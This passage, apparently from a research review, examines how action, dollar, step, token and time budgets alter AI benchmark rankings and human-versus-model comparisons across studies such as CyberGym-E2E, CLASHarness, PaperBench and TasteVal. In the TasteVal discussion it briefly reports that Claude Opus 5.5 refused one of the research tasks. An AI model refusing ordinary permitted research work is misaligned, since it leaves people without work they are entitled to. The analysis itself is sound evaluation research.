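Critics also objected to the squaring. A model that solves every game but takes 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline on every level scores 44%. Under a linear formula, it would score 67%. ARC Prize wants a steep penalty because a linear formula would still give 10% to a model that needed ten times the human actions, which it considers too generous to brute force. The formula is based on an established measure from robot navigation that rewards short paths.

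Later levels carry more weight for a similar reason. An agent can sometimes pass a tutorial by chance, but it usually has to understand the game to pass a late level. The weighting is a sensible way to reward learning, but when a cap ends the run, a model that started slowly can't reach the levels that carry most of the credit.

The other main objection was that the models were tested with a bare harness. ARC Prize answered that general intelligence shouldn't need help designed for one kind of task, and it had evidence that such help transfers poorly. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game they hadn't used, but the score stayed at 0% on another.

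OpenAI's two settings were harder to dismiss because OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both of its harnesses.

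ARC Prize has changed the baseline and the harness in response to experience and criticism, and both changes favor models that learn well but not perfectly. The difference in action limits between people and models has had less attention. The testing policy aims for "the exact same testing procedure for all test-takers", mainly so that neither people nor models have an advantage in information. A limit that applies only to models restricts how much they can find out by playing, though it doesn't reduce the information they start with.

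Researchers could check how much this matters by applying the five-times rule to the human players. *ARC-AGI-3* plots how efficiently people played the 1,614 levels they completed in the public games, but doesn't count how many took more than five times the median. The count would also need to include levels that people abandoned. ARC Prize has released step-by-step recordings of all 342 public plays. If some people broke the limit on an early level and went on to finish the game, that would be direct evidence that the rule can stop a capable player.

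## Can the budget change which model ranks first?

The budget can change which model ranks first, as it did for the forecasting agents tested by Ye and colleagues. With a budget of 30 messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost 11 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro and ranked first among the four models compared earlier. With 50 messages, Gemini 3 Pro led by about two points.

Swaps like this happen when two models' budget curves cross. In 2026, several research teams deliberately varied the budget in dollars, steps, turns or tokens. They found some large swaps and some small enough that a second run might undo them.

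### Dollar limits

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, tested agents on finding and repairing security flaws in open-source programs. An agent gets a program's code, has to find a flaw and demonstrate it, and then has to write a fix that leaves the program working. In the main test, every agent had $10 and 90 minutes per task. The researchers also reported the success rate at lower dollar limits for the first 615 tasks, and ran Claude Opus 4.5 with no dollar limit at all:

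| Model | $1 per task | $2 | $5 | $10 | No dollar limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | not run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | not run |

The clearest change in ranking is between the two Claude models, because both ran in the same harness (Claude Code) under the same limits. At $2 per task, Sonnet solved more than twice as many tasks as Opus, but at $10, Opus solved nearly twice as many as Sonnet. Raising the budget from $5 to $10 added only 0.2 points to Sonnet's score. Opus's tokens cost more, so it got less work done per dollar, and more than half of its runs hit the $10 limit. Sonnet was the better choice of the two for someone with $2 to spend on each task.

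The budget's effect on first place is less clear. Gemini led at every dollar limit up to $10, and Opus with no dollar limit scored 11.5 points more than Gemini's best. But only Opus ran with no dollar limit, and Gemini was still improving at $10. Doubling Gemini's budget from $5 to $10 added 5.2 points, so at that rate it would have needed roughly two more doublings to catch up, within the same 90 minutes. Opus probably would have come first if all four models had run with no dollar limit, but nobody tested that.

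The ranking also depends on whether the budget is set in dollars or minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex beat Sonnet at every dollar limit. When Shi and colleagues varied the time limit instead, Sonnet was slightly ahead at 30 minutes (9.6% to 8.3%), and GPT-5.2-Codex took the lead by 60 minutes (15.3% to 10.6%). The gap at 30 minutes is only about eight tasks, so the two may have been level, but even then GPT-5.2-Codex did not have the clear lead it had under dollar limits.

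A dollar limit penalizes a wasteful harness as well as an expensive model. With $10 per task, Sonnet solved 10.6% of the tasks when run in Claude Code and 5.4% when run in OpenHands. OpenHands reads whole files into the conversation, while Claude Code searches for the relevant lines.

The researchers later tested newer models on an enlarged set of 920 tasks. With $10 per task, Claude Opus 4.6 came last of three at 37.9%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8%) and GPT-5.4 (65.9%). Without the dollar limit, Opus reached 62.6%, which moved it into second place, above Gemini's $10 score but still below GPT-5.4's.

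### Step limits

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work alongside other agents, some of which pass on false or outdated information. For example, another agent may report that a software release is healthy while the monitoring dashboard shows it failing. The agent being tested has to notice the conflict, find out what is true, repair the situation and hand over properly. The benchmark has 600 such tasks, and the agents know the standard limit of 20 steps.

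Each task has a reference solution of 7 to 18 steps, averaging 10.3. The software that generates the tasks, rather than a person, produces these solutions and executes them to guarantee that each task can be solved. The limit is between 1.1 and 2.9 times the reference length, and on the longest tasks it leaves an agent only two steps to spare.

Models differed widely in how often they reached the limit. Claude Opus 5 reached it on 0.5% of tasks and passed 25.2%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash reached it on 89.2% and passed 3.0%. Lai and colleagues attribute this mostly to loops in which the model repeated the same tool calls.

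The results at different reasoning settings support that explanation. With both models still limited to 20 steps, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 13.5% of tasks at low reasoning effort, more than four times its score at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 8.3% at low effort to 12.0% at high effort. So 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro by about five points at low effort but lost to it by nine at high effort. Both differences are well outside the sampling error.

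Gemini 3.8 Flash is the clearest case of a cap understating a model's ability. It passed 12.8% of tasks with 20 steps, 29.2% with 40 and 30.7% with 60. It is presumably also the Gemini model that gained most from extra turns in SynthDCB. The higher limits also cut the cost of each solved task by 21%, to $3.50, because fewer runs ran out of steps before solving the task.

Opus 5 gained less than two points from extra steps, so it would have scored at most about 27% with 40 steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore went from 12 points behind Opus to at least two points ahead. Each of these scores has a standard error of nearly two points, so it's uncertain which model is better with 40 steps. It's much clearer that Opus's 12-point lead came almost entirely from the 20-step limit.

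GPT-6 Astra leads the published ranking with 28.7%. Its runs averaged 26.1 steps, so its limit was apparently higher than 20, and it reached that limit on only 1.0% of tasks. If every model had been limited to 20 steps, many of Astra's runs would have ended early, and Opus 5 might well have come first. With a limit of 40 for every model, Gemini 3.8 Flash might have tied with Astra or finished slightly ahead.

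*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the step limit over a much wider range. Its agents use 3D modeling software to match pictures or video, in tasks such as arranging furniture, finding where a camera stood and animating a cupboard door. The study tests ten commercial models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which makes eleven configurations. On the published leaderboard, the limit is between 30 and 80 steps depending on the type of task, and overall scores run from 38.6 to 50.2.

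Zhao and colleagues saved each agent's work at step limits from 10 to 150 and graded each saved version as if the run had ended there. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points over that range, and the order of the configurations changed. They plot the score curves but do not list which pairs swapped places.

The swaps are unsurprising because the gains varied more than the leaderboard scores. The biggest gain was 15.7 points larger than the smallest, while 11.6 points separate first from last on the leaderboard. Much of this variation comes from one type of task, finding the camera's position, where gains ranged from 15.7 to 79.2 points. The overall score is an average of five task types, so that difference alone could shift two configurations by 12.7 points relative to each other. On the animated cupboards and drawers, extra steps changed scores by between −3.0 and +6.1 points, and for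 at least one configuration the later edits made the result worse.

When the researchers graded the agents' work at step 10, the agents still had many more steps available, so the curves probably understate what some of them could do under a real 10-step limit. This may explain some of the ranking swaps at low step counts.

### A model trained for long runs

The budget can even reverse the ranking of a model and its improved version. AI companies commonly improve agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks over many turns, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to success. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* compares small open models before and after this training, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the turn limit.

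The table shows results for Qwen3-8B before and after training with GRPO, the study's main training method. Each score is the share of tasks the model solved in at least one of eight runs.

| Task and full limit | Untrained, quarter of turns | Trained, quarter of turns | Untrained, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation (70 turns) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
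| Programming (10 turns) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Tool use (24 turns) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Database queries (10 turns) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The trained model lost on all four tasks with a quarter of the turns but was ahead on all four with half the turns. Only the 11-point loss on programming is convincing, because the other three are small. The result also varies with the training method. After PPO, another standard method, the model was already ahead at a quarter of the turns on grid navigation (40.4% to 34.0%) and tool use. But on programming and database queries, all three methods tested left the model worse off at the tightest limit.

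The models were run under each limit and told how many turns remained, so the trained model wasn't losing because longer runs had been cut short. The researchers also calculated how many tasks could be solved within each limit, and the trained model failed to pull ahead even where that number was well above its score.

The researchers then compared the next moves of the trained and untrained versions of the smaller Qwen3-4B in the same situations. The trained version made the better move in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations. Right after a mistake that the researchers had deliberately inserted, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained version was also more likely to solve the task from there (on programming, 38.5% against 22.9% for the untrained version).

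So the training had mostly taught the model to recover from errors, which uses up turns. Similarly, a programmer who writes a rough draft and debugs it well will beat a careful programmer if both have an afternoon, but may lose if both have only ten minutes.

The disadvantage was avoidable. When the researchers varied the turn limit during training, from a tenth of the full number up to all of it, the GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B beat the untrained model on all four tasks at every limit. It scored 45.5% on programming with a quarter of the turns, for example, and with all of them it still did slightly better than the ordinary trained version. The swap in ranking therefore came from training only with generous limits. It is unclear whether commercial models have the same weakness, since this study covers two small models. If they do, a benchmark with a tight cap will undervalue the training that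 made them better at long tasks.

### Token budgets far above the usual ones

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI, June 2026) is the broadest test of larger budgets so far. It covers five benchmarks and six models, three successive versions each of Claude Opus and GPT, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark, and the harness summarized older messages so that long runs could continue.

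Models could also submit an answer, carry on working and submit another, up to 999 times. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, while in the rest it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A run ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points | At the largest budget |
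|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Flat for all six models, within the usual budget |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Flat for five of six without feedback |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Flat for the two oldest models, mostly still rising for the others |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Still rising for all six |
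| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as "still rising" if it gains at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, so a gain of only 0.3 points from the last doubling is enough. The gain on TerminalBench is small partly because its usual budget was already close to the study's limit. The average gain on FrontierMath is larger, at 11.7 points, but the study used only twelve of its problems, so this comes to about one and a half problems.

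A flat curve can also mean either that the models stopped producing new approaches or that they ran out of tokens. On most of these benchmarks it meant the former, at least in this harness. Runs without feedback nearly always ended because the model was repeating itself, and at most 8% used up their tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% of such runs used up their tokens.

The researchers also reused earlier UK AISI data on hacking. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a long simulated attack with up to 100 million tokens, two of five models leveled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed unable to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the attack.

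Larger budgets helped newer models more on several of these benchmarks. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 leveled off early, while their successors mostly kept improving with more budget. To explain the newer models' gains, the researchers separated three possible improvements: solving more of the tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, and solving them with fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that could be analyzed this way, were more reliable on five, and used fewer tokens on four. Their advantage therefore came mostly from solving more tasks, and a tight budget hides some of that advantage.

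This doesn't usually put older models ahead of newer ones, though. The newer models also tended to start solving tasks at lower budgets, so they led at both low and high budgets. A tight budget makes their lead look smaller than it is, as it probably does with UK AISI's time horizons.

### More attempts instead of longer ones

Allowing more submissions or more separate attempts tends to narrow the gap between old and new models, whereas allowing more tokens tends to widen it. Being able to resubmit raised scores on all five benchmarks, by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models generally gained less from resubmitting because they more often got the answer right the first time.

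The researchers also compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Ten short runs did much better on question answering, raising the average from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench (where success meant scoring above the median). The gain was under three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where an attempt needs many tokens before it makes progress.

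Newer models tended to gain less from using ten short runs instead of one long one. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs. With only six models, this is weak evidence, but the trend was the same on all five benchmarks. An evaluator with 10 million tokens to spend on each problem would probably see a larger lead for the newest models in one long run than in ten short ones.

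The gain from resubmitting also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when models were told whether they had been right, and 9.3 when they weren't. Even the scores without feedback are generous, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later changed its answer, and a person using the model wouldn't know which submission to pick. Scores fell on most of the benchmarks when only the first or last submission counted.

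### How much of this is noise?

Wiedmann and colleagues repeated every test of their scientific-software agents five times, which few evaluators do. They varied the model, the instructions, the time limit and other settings. In 42% of the resulting configurations, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% on a set of astronomy questions to 72% on an RNA-folding task. Among runs that made a real attempt, more than half of the variation in scores was between runs of the same configuration. The researchers conclude that reliable comparisons require about five runs per configuration.

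This variation is in how one configuration does on one task. If scores on whole benchmarks varied as much, nearly every swap in this section would be in doubt, but a benchmark with 600 tasks averages out most of the variation. A single pass through Lai and colleagues' tasks therefore gives a standard error of under two points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's gain of 16 points is far too large to be noise, and so is the reversal between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in the security tests.

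Close rankings are less reliable. On the leaderboard of Zhao and colleagues, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.3 points, but without two of the ten animated scenes, Opus would lead by 0.2. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks, Doubao came first 64% of the time, Opus 19% and GPT-5.4 17%. They ran each configuration only once per task, so these percentages don't include the further uncertainty from variation between runs. If any of these three models swapped places at a different step limit, that would be weak evidence that the budget had caused the change.

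Changing the harness can also change a model's rank, even when the step limit stays the same. Zhao and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code with the same step limits, and its overall score fell from 39.5 to 34.6, which would move it from second-to-last to last on the leaderboard. The two harnesses divide the work into steps differently, so a 30-step limit allows a different amount of work in each.

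### When more time lowers a score

Wiedmann and colleagues found exceptions to the capped-score formula's assumption that a larger budget can only help. When they gave the small and medium-sized models more time, more runs finished, but the average score of the finished runs fell. For the largest model, both rose. The same pattern appeared for small and large models when the researchers added two medical tasks.

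Part of this pattern probably comes from which runs get counted. Unfinished runs have no score in this study, so if extra time lets a struggling agent submit a poor answer, the average drops even though no individual run got worse. If unfinished runs had been scored as zero, the average might have risen. However, the pattern largely held when the researchers looked only at configurations that finished under every time limit. They suggest that more time helps an agent that knows what to do, and otherwise mainly lets it continue with a bad approach until it submits something.

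Extra time therefore tends to widen the gap between strong and weak models in this test. The time limit also affects some models much more than others. It mattered more for Claude Sonnet 5 than anything else the researchers varied, while the open models were affected most by how much information the agent had about the task. A comparison between Sonnet 5 and one of those models could easily turn out differently at five minutes than at 20.

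### When the order holds

The ranking is most stable when tasks are short compared with the budget. In an easier version of the security test by Shi and colleagues, agents were given the flaw and only had to fix it. Removing the dollar limit raised Opus 4.6 from 84.1% to 85.8%, and it stayed in second place between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the full task, where agents had to find the flaw first, removing the same limit added almost 25 points. HealthBench scores also changed little when the budget rose from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, so only nearly tied models could swap places.

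The order also tends to hold when one model is both faster and better in the end, as with the newer models in the UK AISI study. GPT-5.4's first place in the security test is also robust, because its main rival had no dollar limit and still ranked below it.

Evaluators can sometimes rule out that a higher cap would change which model ranks first, without rerunning anything. They add the share of the trailing model's runs that the cap stopped to that model's score. If the total is still below the leader's score, the trailing model could not overtake it.

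In Lai and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 20.8% of tasks and reached the step limit on fewer than 3.3%. Even if it had passed all of the tasks where it reached the limit, it would have scored at most about 24%, below the 25.2% that Opus 5 scored with 20 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24.5% and reached the limit on 1.2%, so it could in principle have scored 25.7% and overtaken Opus. The limit stopped 89.2% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's runs, which is too many for this calculation to be useful. Only a rerun with more steps would show whether Gemini could overtake Opus.

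The calculation isn't proof, because both models knew their limit and might have worked differently with a larger one. It also applies only to these 600 tasks, and a different set could easily erase the margin of about one point between Sonnet's best case and Opus's actual score.

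## Can the budget change whether humans or models come out ahead?

The budget can change whether a person or a model comes out ahead, just as it can change which of two models does. On research tasks in 2024 and 2025, agents tended to be ahead when both sides had a few hours, and people were ahead when both had a few days. By late 2026 that pattern had weakened, and on one set of research tasks the best model beat experts who worked under the same main limits.

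### An early lead that ran out

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning research. An agent gets one of 20 published papers without the original code and has to write programs that reproduce the results. The benchmark runs these programs on a fresh machine, and a language model grades them against a detailed rubric. The score is the weighted share of requirements met.

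For the human baseline, the researchers recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. Participants worked part-time over four weeks and logged their hours. After the first week, only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued. OpenAI's o1 worked on the same papers for 36 hours, in a harness that kept it from quitting early.

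o1 led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour. People scored little in the early hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, people reached 41.4% and o1 reached 26.6%. PaperBench's main tests stop models at 12 hours. If both sides had stopped then, people would not yet have overtaken o1.

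The two sides worked under different conditions, and most of the differences helped the people:

| Condition | People | o1 | Who it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Best of three | Average of three | People |
| Work before the final comparison | 48 hours | 36 hours | People, but only slightly, since o1 had leveled off |
| Calendar time | Up to four weeks | 36 hours | People, who could think about the problem off the clock |
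| Choice of paper | The ones they felt surest about | No choice | People |
| AI assistants | Allowed | None | People |
| Hardware | One A10 GPU, or a faster A100 for four attempts | One A10 GPU | People, slightly |

o1 led early despite these disadvantages, so its early lead is well supported. The 15-point human lead at the end would probably have been smaller under equal conditions. It probably wouldn't have disappeared, though. o1 was no longer improving, and its average scores in the main tests varied little from run to run, so keeping the best of its three runs would likely have added only a few points.

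### Has the crossing moved?

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with 2026 models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 survey, found no newer results for PaperBench's human comparison or for an earlier comparison that showed the same pattern.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, ran newer agents on all 20 papers, with 24 hours for each. GPT-5.5 scored 29.5% in OpenAI's Codex harness, and GLM-5 scored 33.7% in a harness that divides the work among specialized agents. Both scores are below the human score of 41.4%, but the humans attempted only three papers, had twice as many hours and were graded by a different model. The choice of papers matters a lot, since GPT-5.5's scores ranged from 1.5% on one paper to 57.1% on another. These results can't show whether people would still overtake the agents, or when.

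Agents have at least caught up with humans on writing the code. One version of PaperBench grades the code without running it. On the three papers with a human score, *DeepCode* (2025) reports 75.9% ± 4.5 points for its agent and 72.4% for the best of three human attempts, which is close enough to call a tie. But Starace and colleagues found that scores on this version correlate only weakly with scores on the full test, where the experiments also have to run and give the right results.

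Other long tasks suggest that strong agents no longer level off after an hour. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a team at ByteDance gave agents 134 tasks that take experts an average of 57 hours. The agents' average scores were still rising late in 12-hour runs, and smaller sets of tasks showed the same kind of curve over 28 and 72 hours. The team describes the average score after t hours as

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

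where S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls how steep the rise is. With β = 1, an agent is at half its ceiling at t_mid, at three-quarters after three times as long, and at nine-tenths after nine times as long. An agent with a short t_mid can lead a person for many hours and still lose if the person's ceiling is higher. *EdgeBench* doesn't include human scores at different times, so it can't show where that would happen.

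Agents also still plateau early in some settings. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), agents design electronic circuits. Raising the time limit from two hours to six added 14 to 20 points for all five combinations of model and harness in the main comparison. But when one model was tested at different levels of reasoning effort, only the two highest levels gained anything after two hours. In every low-effort run that was still unsuccessful after six hours, the agent had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour. Comparing the low-effort model with a person would probably show much the same crossing as with o1.

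In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) tried to find the budget in dollars at which humans and agents perform equally well. It used a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. METR estimates that each 1% speedup cost humans about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, based on interviews with contributors and a language model's estimates. It then let agents spend up to $10,000 each over five days.

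Claude Opus 4.8 made more progress per dollar than people up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 did so up to about $2,300. Beyond those budgets, people came out ahead. The final version Opus 4.8 produced trained about 1.5% faster than the starting point, while $10,000 of human work would have bought an improvement of about 4% at METR's estimated rate. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress.

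The result depends heavily on how much we estimate a 1% speedup costs people. If it costs $1,000, Opus's lead ends at a budget of $120. If it costs $10,000, the lead lasts until $14,400. So we can't be confident which side is ahead at a budget of $1,000.

METR's accounting also understates the human cost. The agents' costs include GPU time, which made up 70% to 90% of the total in most runs, but the human estimate leaves it out. The human estimate also omits the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one of them put at about 500 hours over the year. On the other hand, the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus's speedup, because some of the changes were too brittle.

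People may still have a clear advantage on work that is harder to score. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent did a lot of engineering in six days, but experts rejected both of its papers.

The human and model performance curves don't have to cross as the budget changes. In a second note from the same week, METR (2026) points out that some measures of this kind stop working once an agent matches or beats people at every budget. GPT-6 Astra has come close to doing so on ARC-AGI-3, where it used fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level.

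### Tokens and human hours

A cap can also change how a model compares with people even when the two never compete directly. A time horizon measures a model's ability in human working hours, and changing the token limit changes that number.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, examines how many tokens agents need for tasks of different lengths. It covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of UK AISI's own hacking tasks. For each task, the researchers took the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had succeeded, and compared it with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is roughly a power law:

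tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Since the data include only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, wasteful runs probably don't explain the trend. UK AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Those figures rise faster than the fitted exponents predict, so they are only a loose guide.

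Under a fixed cap, agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. Suppose a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens and the tokens needed grow in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1). A cap of 2.5 million tokens then covers tasks of up to two and a half hours, and a cap of 50 million covers tasks of up to 50 hours. Under the lower cap, an agent fails every ten-hour task, however capable it is. The experts whose attempts set the task lengths had no token limit, so those tasks still count as ones a person can do in ten hours.

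UK AISI found that the strongest models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours when the budget per task was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The models, tasks and human times were the same. The low cap had turned successes on long tasks into failures, which moved the 80% point to a shorter task length. A reader who saw only the 2-hour figure would expect the models to fail much more often on a task that takes an expert five hours than they do with the larger budget.

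But the cap wasn't the only reason models failed long tasks. Given the fitted exponents, 20 times as many tokens should cover tasks 20 to 72 times as long, but the horizon grew only about sevenfold. Many long tasks must therefore have been too hard for the models to complete, or to complete reliably, even with plenty of tokens left.

The 14-hour figure is also less certain than the 2-hour one. The longest task in UK AISI's earlier hacking test takes an expert about 12 hours, so if the task set hasn't changed, 14 hours is an extrapolation. A separate exercise gives more direct evidence that low caps understate what models can do. UK AISI estimates that its simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

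The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so for models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, a 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. A forecast of when models will match experts on week-long tasks would therefore probably be too late if it used the 2.5-million-token trend.

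UK AISI has tested the link between tokens and human time only for software and hacking, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. METR also asked people to hurry, which biases the human times downward and shortens every model's measured horizon.

### The same limits for both sides

Two benchmarks from October 2026 come much closer to testing people and models under equal limits. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well researchers choose experiments and interpret the results. Its eight tasks are in AI development, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a coding assistant, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back.

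The human experts and the models both had 40 hours of computation on one H100 GPU and 120 hours of elapsed time. The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The models attempted each task six times.

Jaffe and Sherburn report the result as a compute multiplier. They take the lower of the two final scores and compare how much GPU time each side needed to reach it. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

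| Model | Compute multiplier (experts = 1) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |

Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts on this measure, while the results for Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 are consistent with either side being ahead. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but its multiplier hardly changes when the comparison is limited to the other seven. The figures for the newest models are somewhat indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared those models with Opus 5.0, then converted the results using Opus 5.0's comparison with the experts.

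o1 did far worse here than its early lead on PaperBench would suggest. The experts needed an estimated 7% of its GPU budget, or less than three hours, to match its final score. The likely reason is that o1 led on PaperBench by writing code quickly. In *TasteVal* the same assistant writes everyone's code, and the main budget counts GPU time, so fast coding was no help.

Some differences between the two sides remain, and they don't all point the same way:

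- **Number of attempts.** The human baseline is the best of at least two attempts, while a model's result is an average over six. This favors the experts.
- **AI help.** The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now would. This makes the models look better than they would against experts working normally.
- **Tokens.** The models could think for as many tokens as they liked within the 120 hours. More thinking seems to help, since Opus 5.0's multiplier rose with the number of tokens it used.
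- **Money.** An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Equal spending would probably increase the model's lead, but it would also allow the model about 32 runs and many times the GPU hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with fast, reliable scoring, which may suit models better than ordinary research does. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts didn't attempt this version, so the lower figure compares a model without scores to people who had them. It's unclear who would lead if neither side could see a score. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

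*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) matched the number of attempts. Its 20 text games have hidden and often strange rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion but hard work doesn't. Players try to improve over repeated rounds, called episodes.

People and agents both had five episodes in each of the 15 normal games and ten in each of the five harder ones. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the agents went through each set of episodes three times, with no memory of the previous set. A score of 100 equals the game's reference score, which is usually the best possible score.

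| Player | Best episode | Average over all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Top three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 |

The best human players beat the best agent by 2.5 points, but the best agent beat the average human player by 38 points. Even with the same number of episodes on each side, whether humans or agents come out ahead depends on which people we count.

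The 2.5-point human lead also doesn't come from a fair comparison of one person with one agent. Li and colleagues picked the top scorer separately for each game, so the "best person" may be a combination of up to 20 people. Picking the best of 21 to 30 players is much like giving humans that many tries. For agents, the researchers averaged three tries instead. If an agent's best episodes in the three sets score 40, 60 and 80, it gets 60, but the rule for the top human would give it 80. If the researchers had kept each agent's best set, the human lead could easily have disappeared.

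The agents had an advantage in tools because they could write programs, while people played without AI or code. In a game about predicting the outputs of a hidden machine, Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the rule and then reached the maximum score. Students working by hand couldn't run such a search, however many episodes they had.

### What people do with another attempt

The top human players in *Learn2Play Bench* had the highest single scores but lower averages than the leading agents. Li and colleagues think this is because people vary their strategy more, while agents stick with something that works reasonably well. Varying strategy lowers scores in most episodes but sometimes leads to a better approach.

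Their game logs give some support to this. In games that stay the same between episodes, the average similarity between actions in consecutive episodes was 0.54 for the top three people and 0.66 for agents, where 1 means identical. Right after their score dropped, people beat their previous record on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

The second comparison is weak. The human figure is 13 out of 39 cases, so the gap could be due to chance. It also covers only the three people with the highest scores, and choosing people this way tends to favor those who set new personal bests. The agents all used Opus 5 with various memory methods, including one that kept nothing between episodes, and none was among the study's highest-scoring agents.

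People don't always use the attempts they are given. In the hidden-machine game, players can run tests before making their predictions. One of the two best human players ran 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests over the five episodes, and the other ran 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. They may have stopped testing because they were confident, tired or fed up. Giving such players ten episodes instead of five might make little difference.

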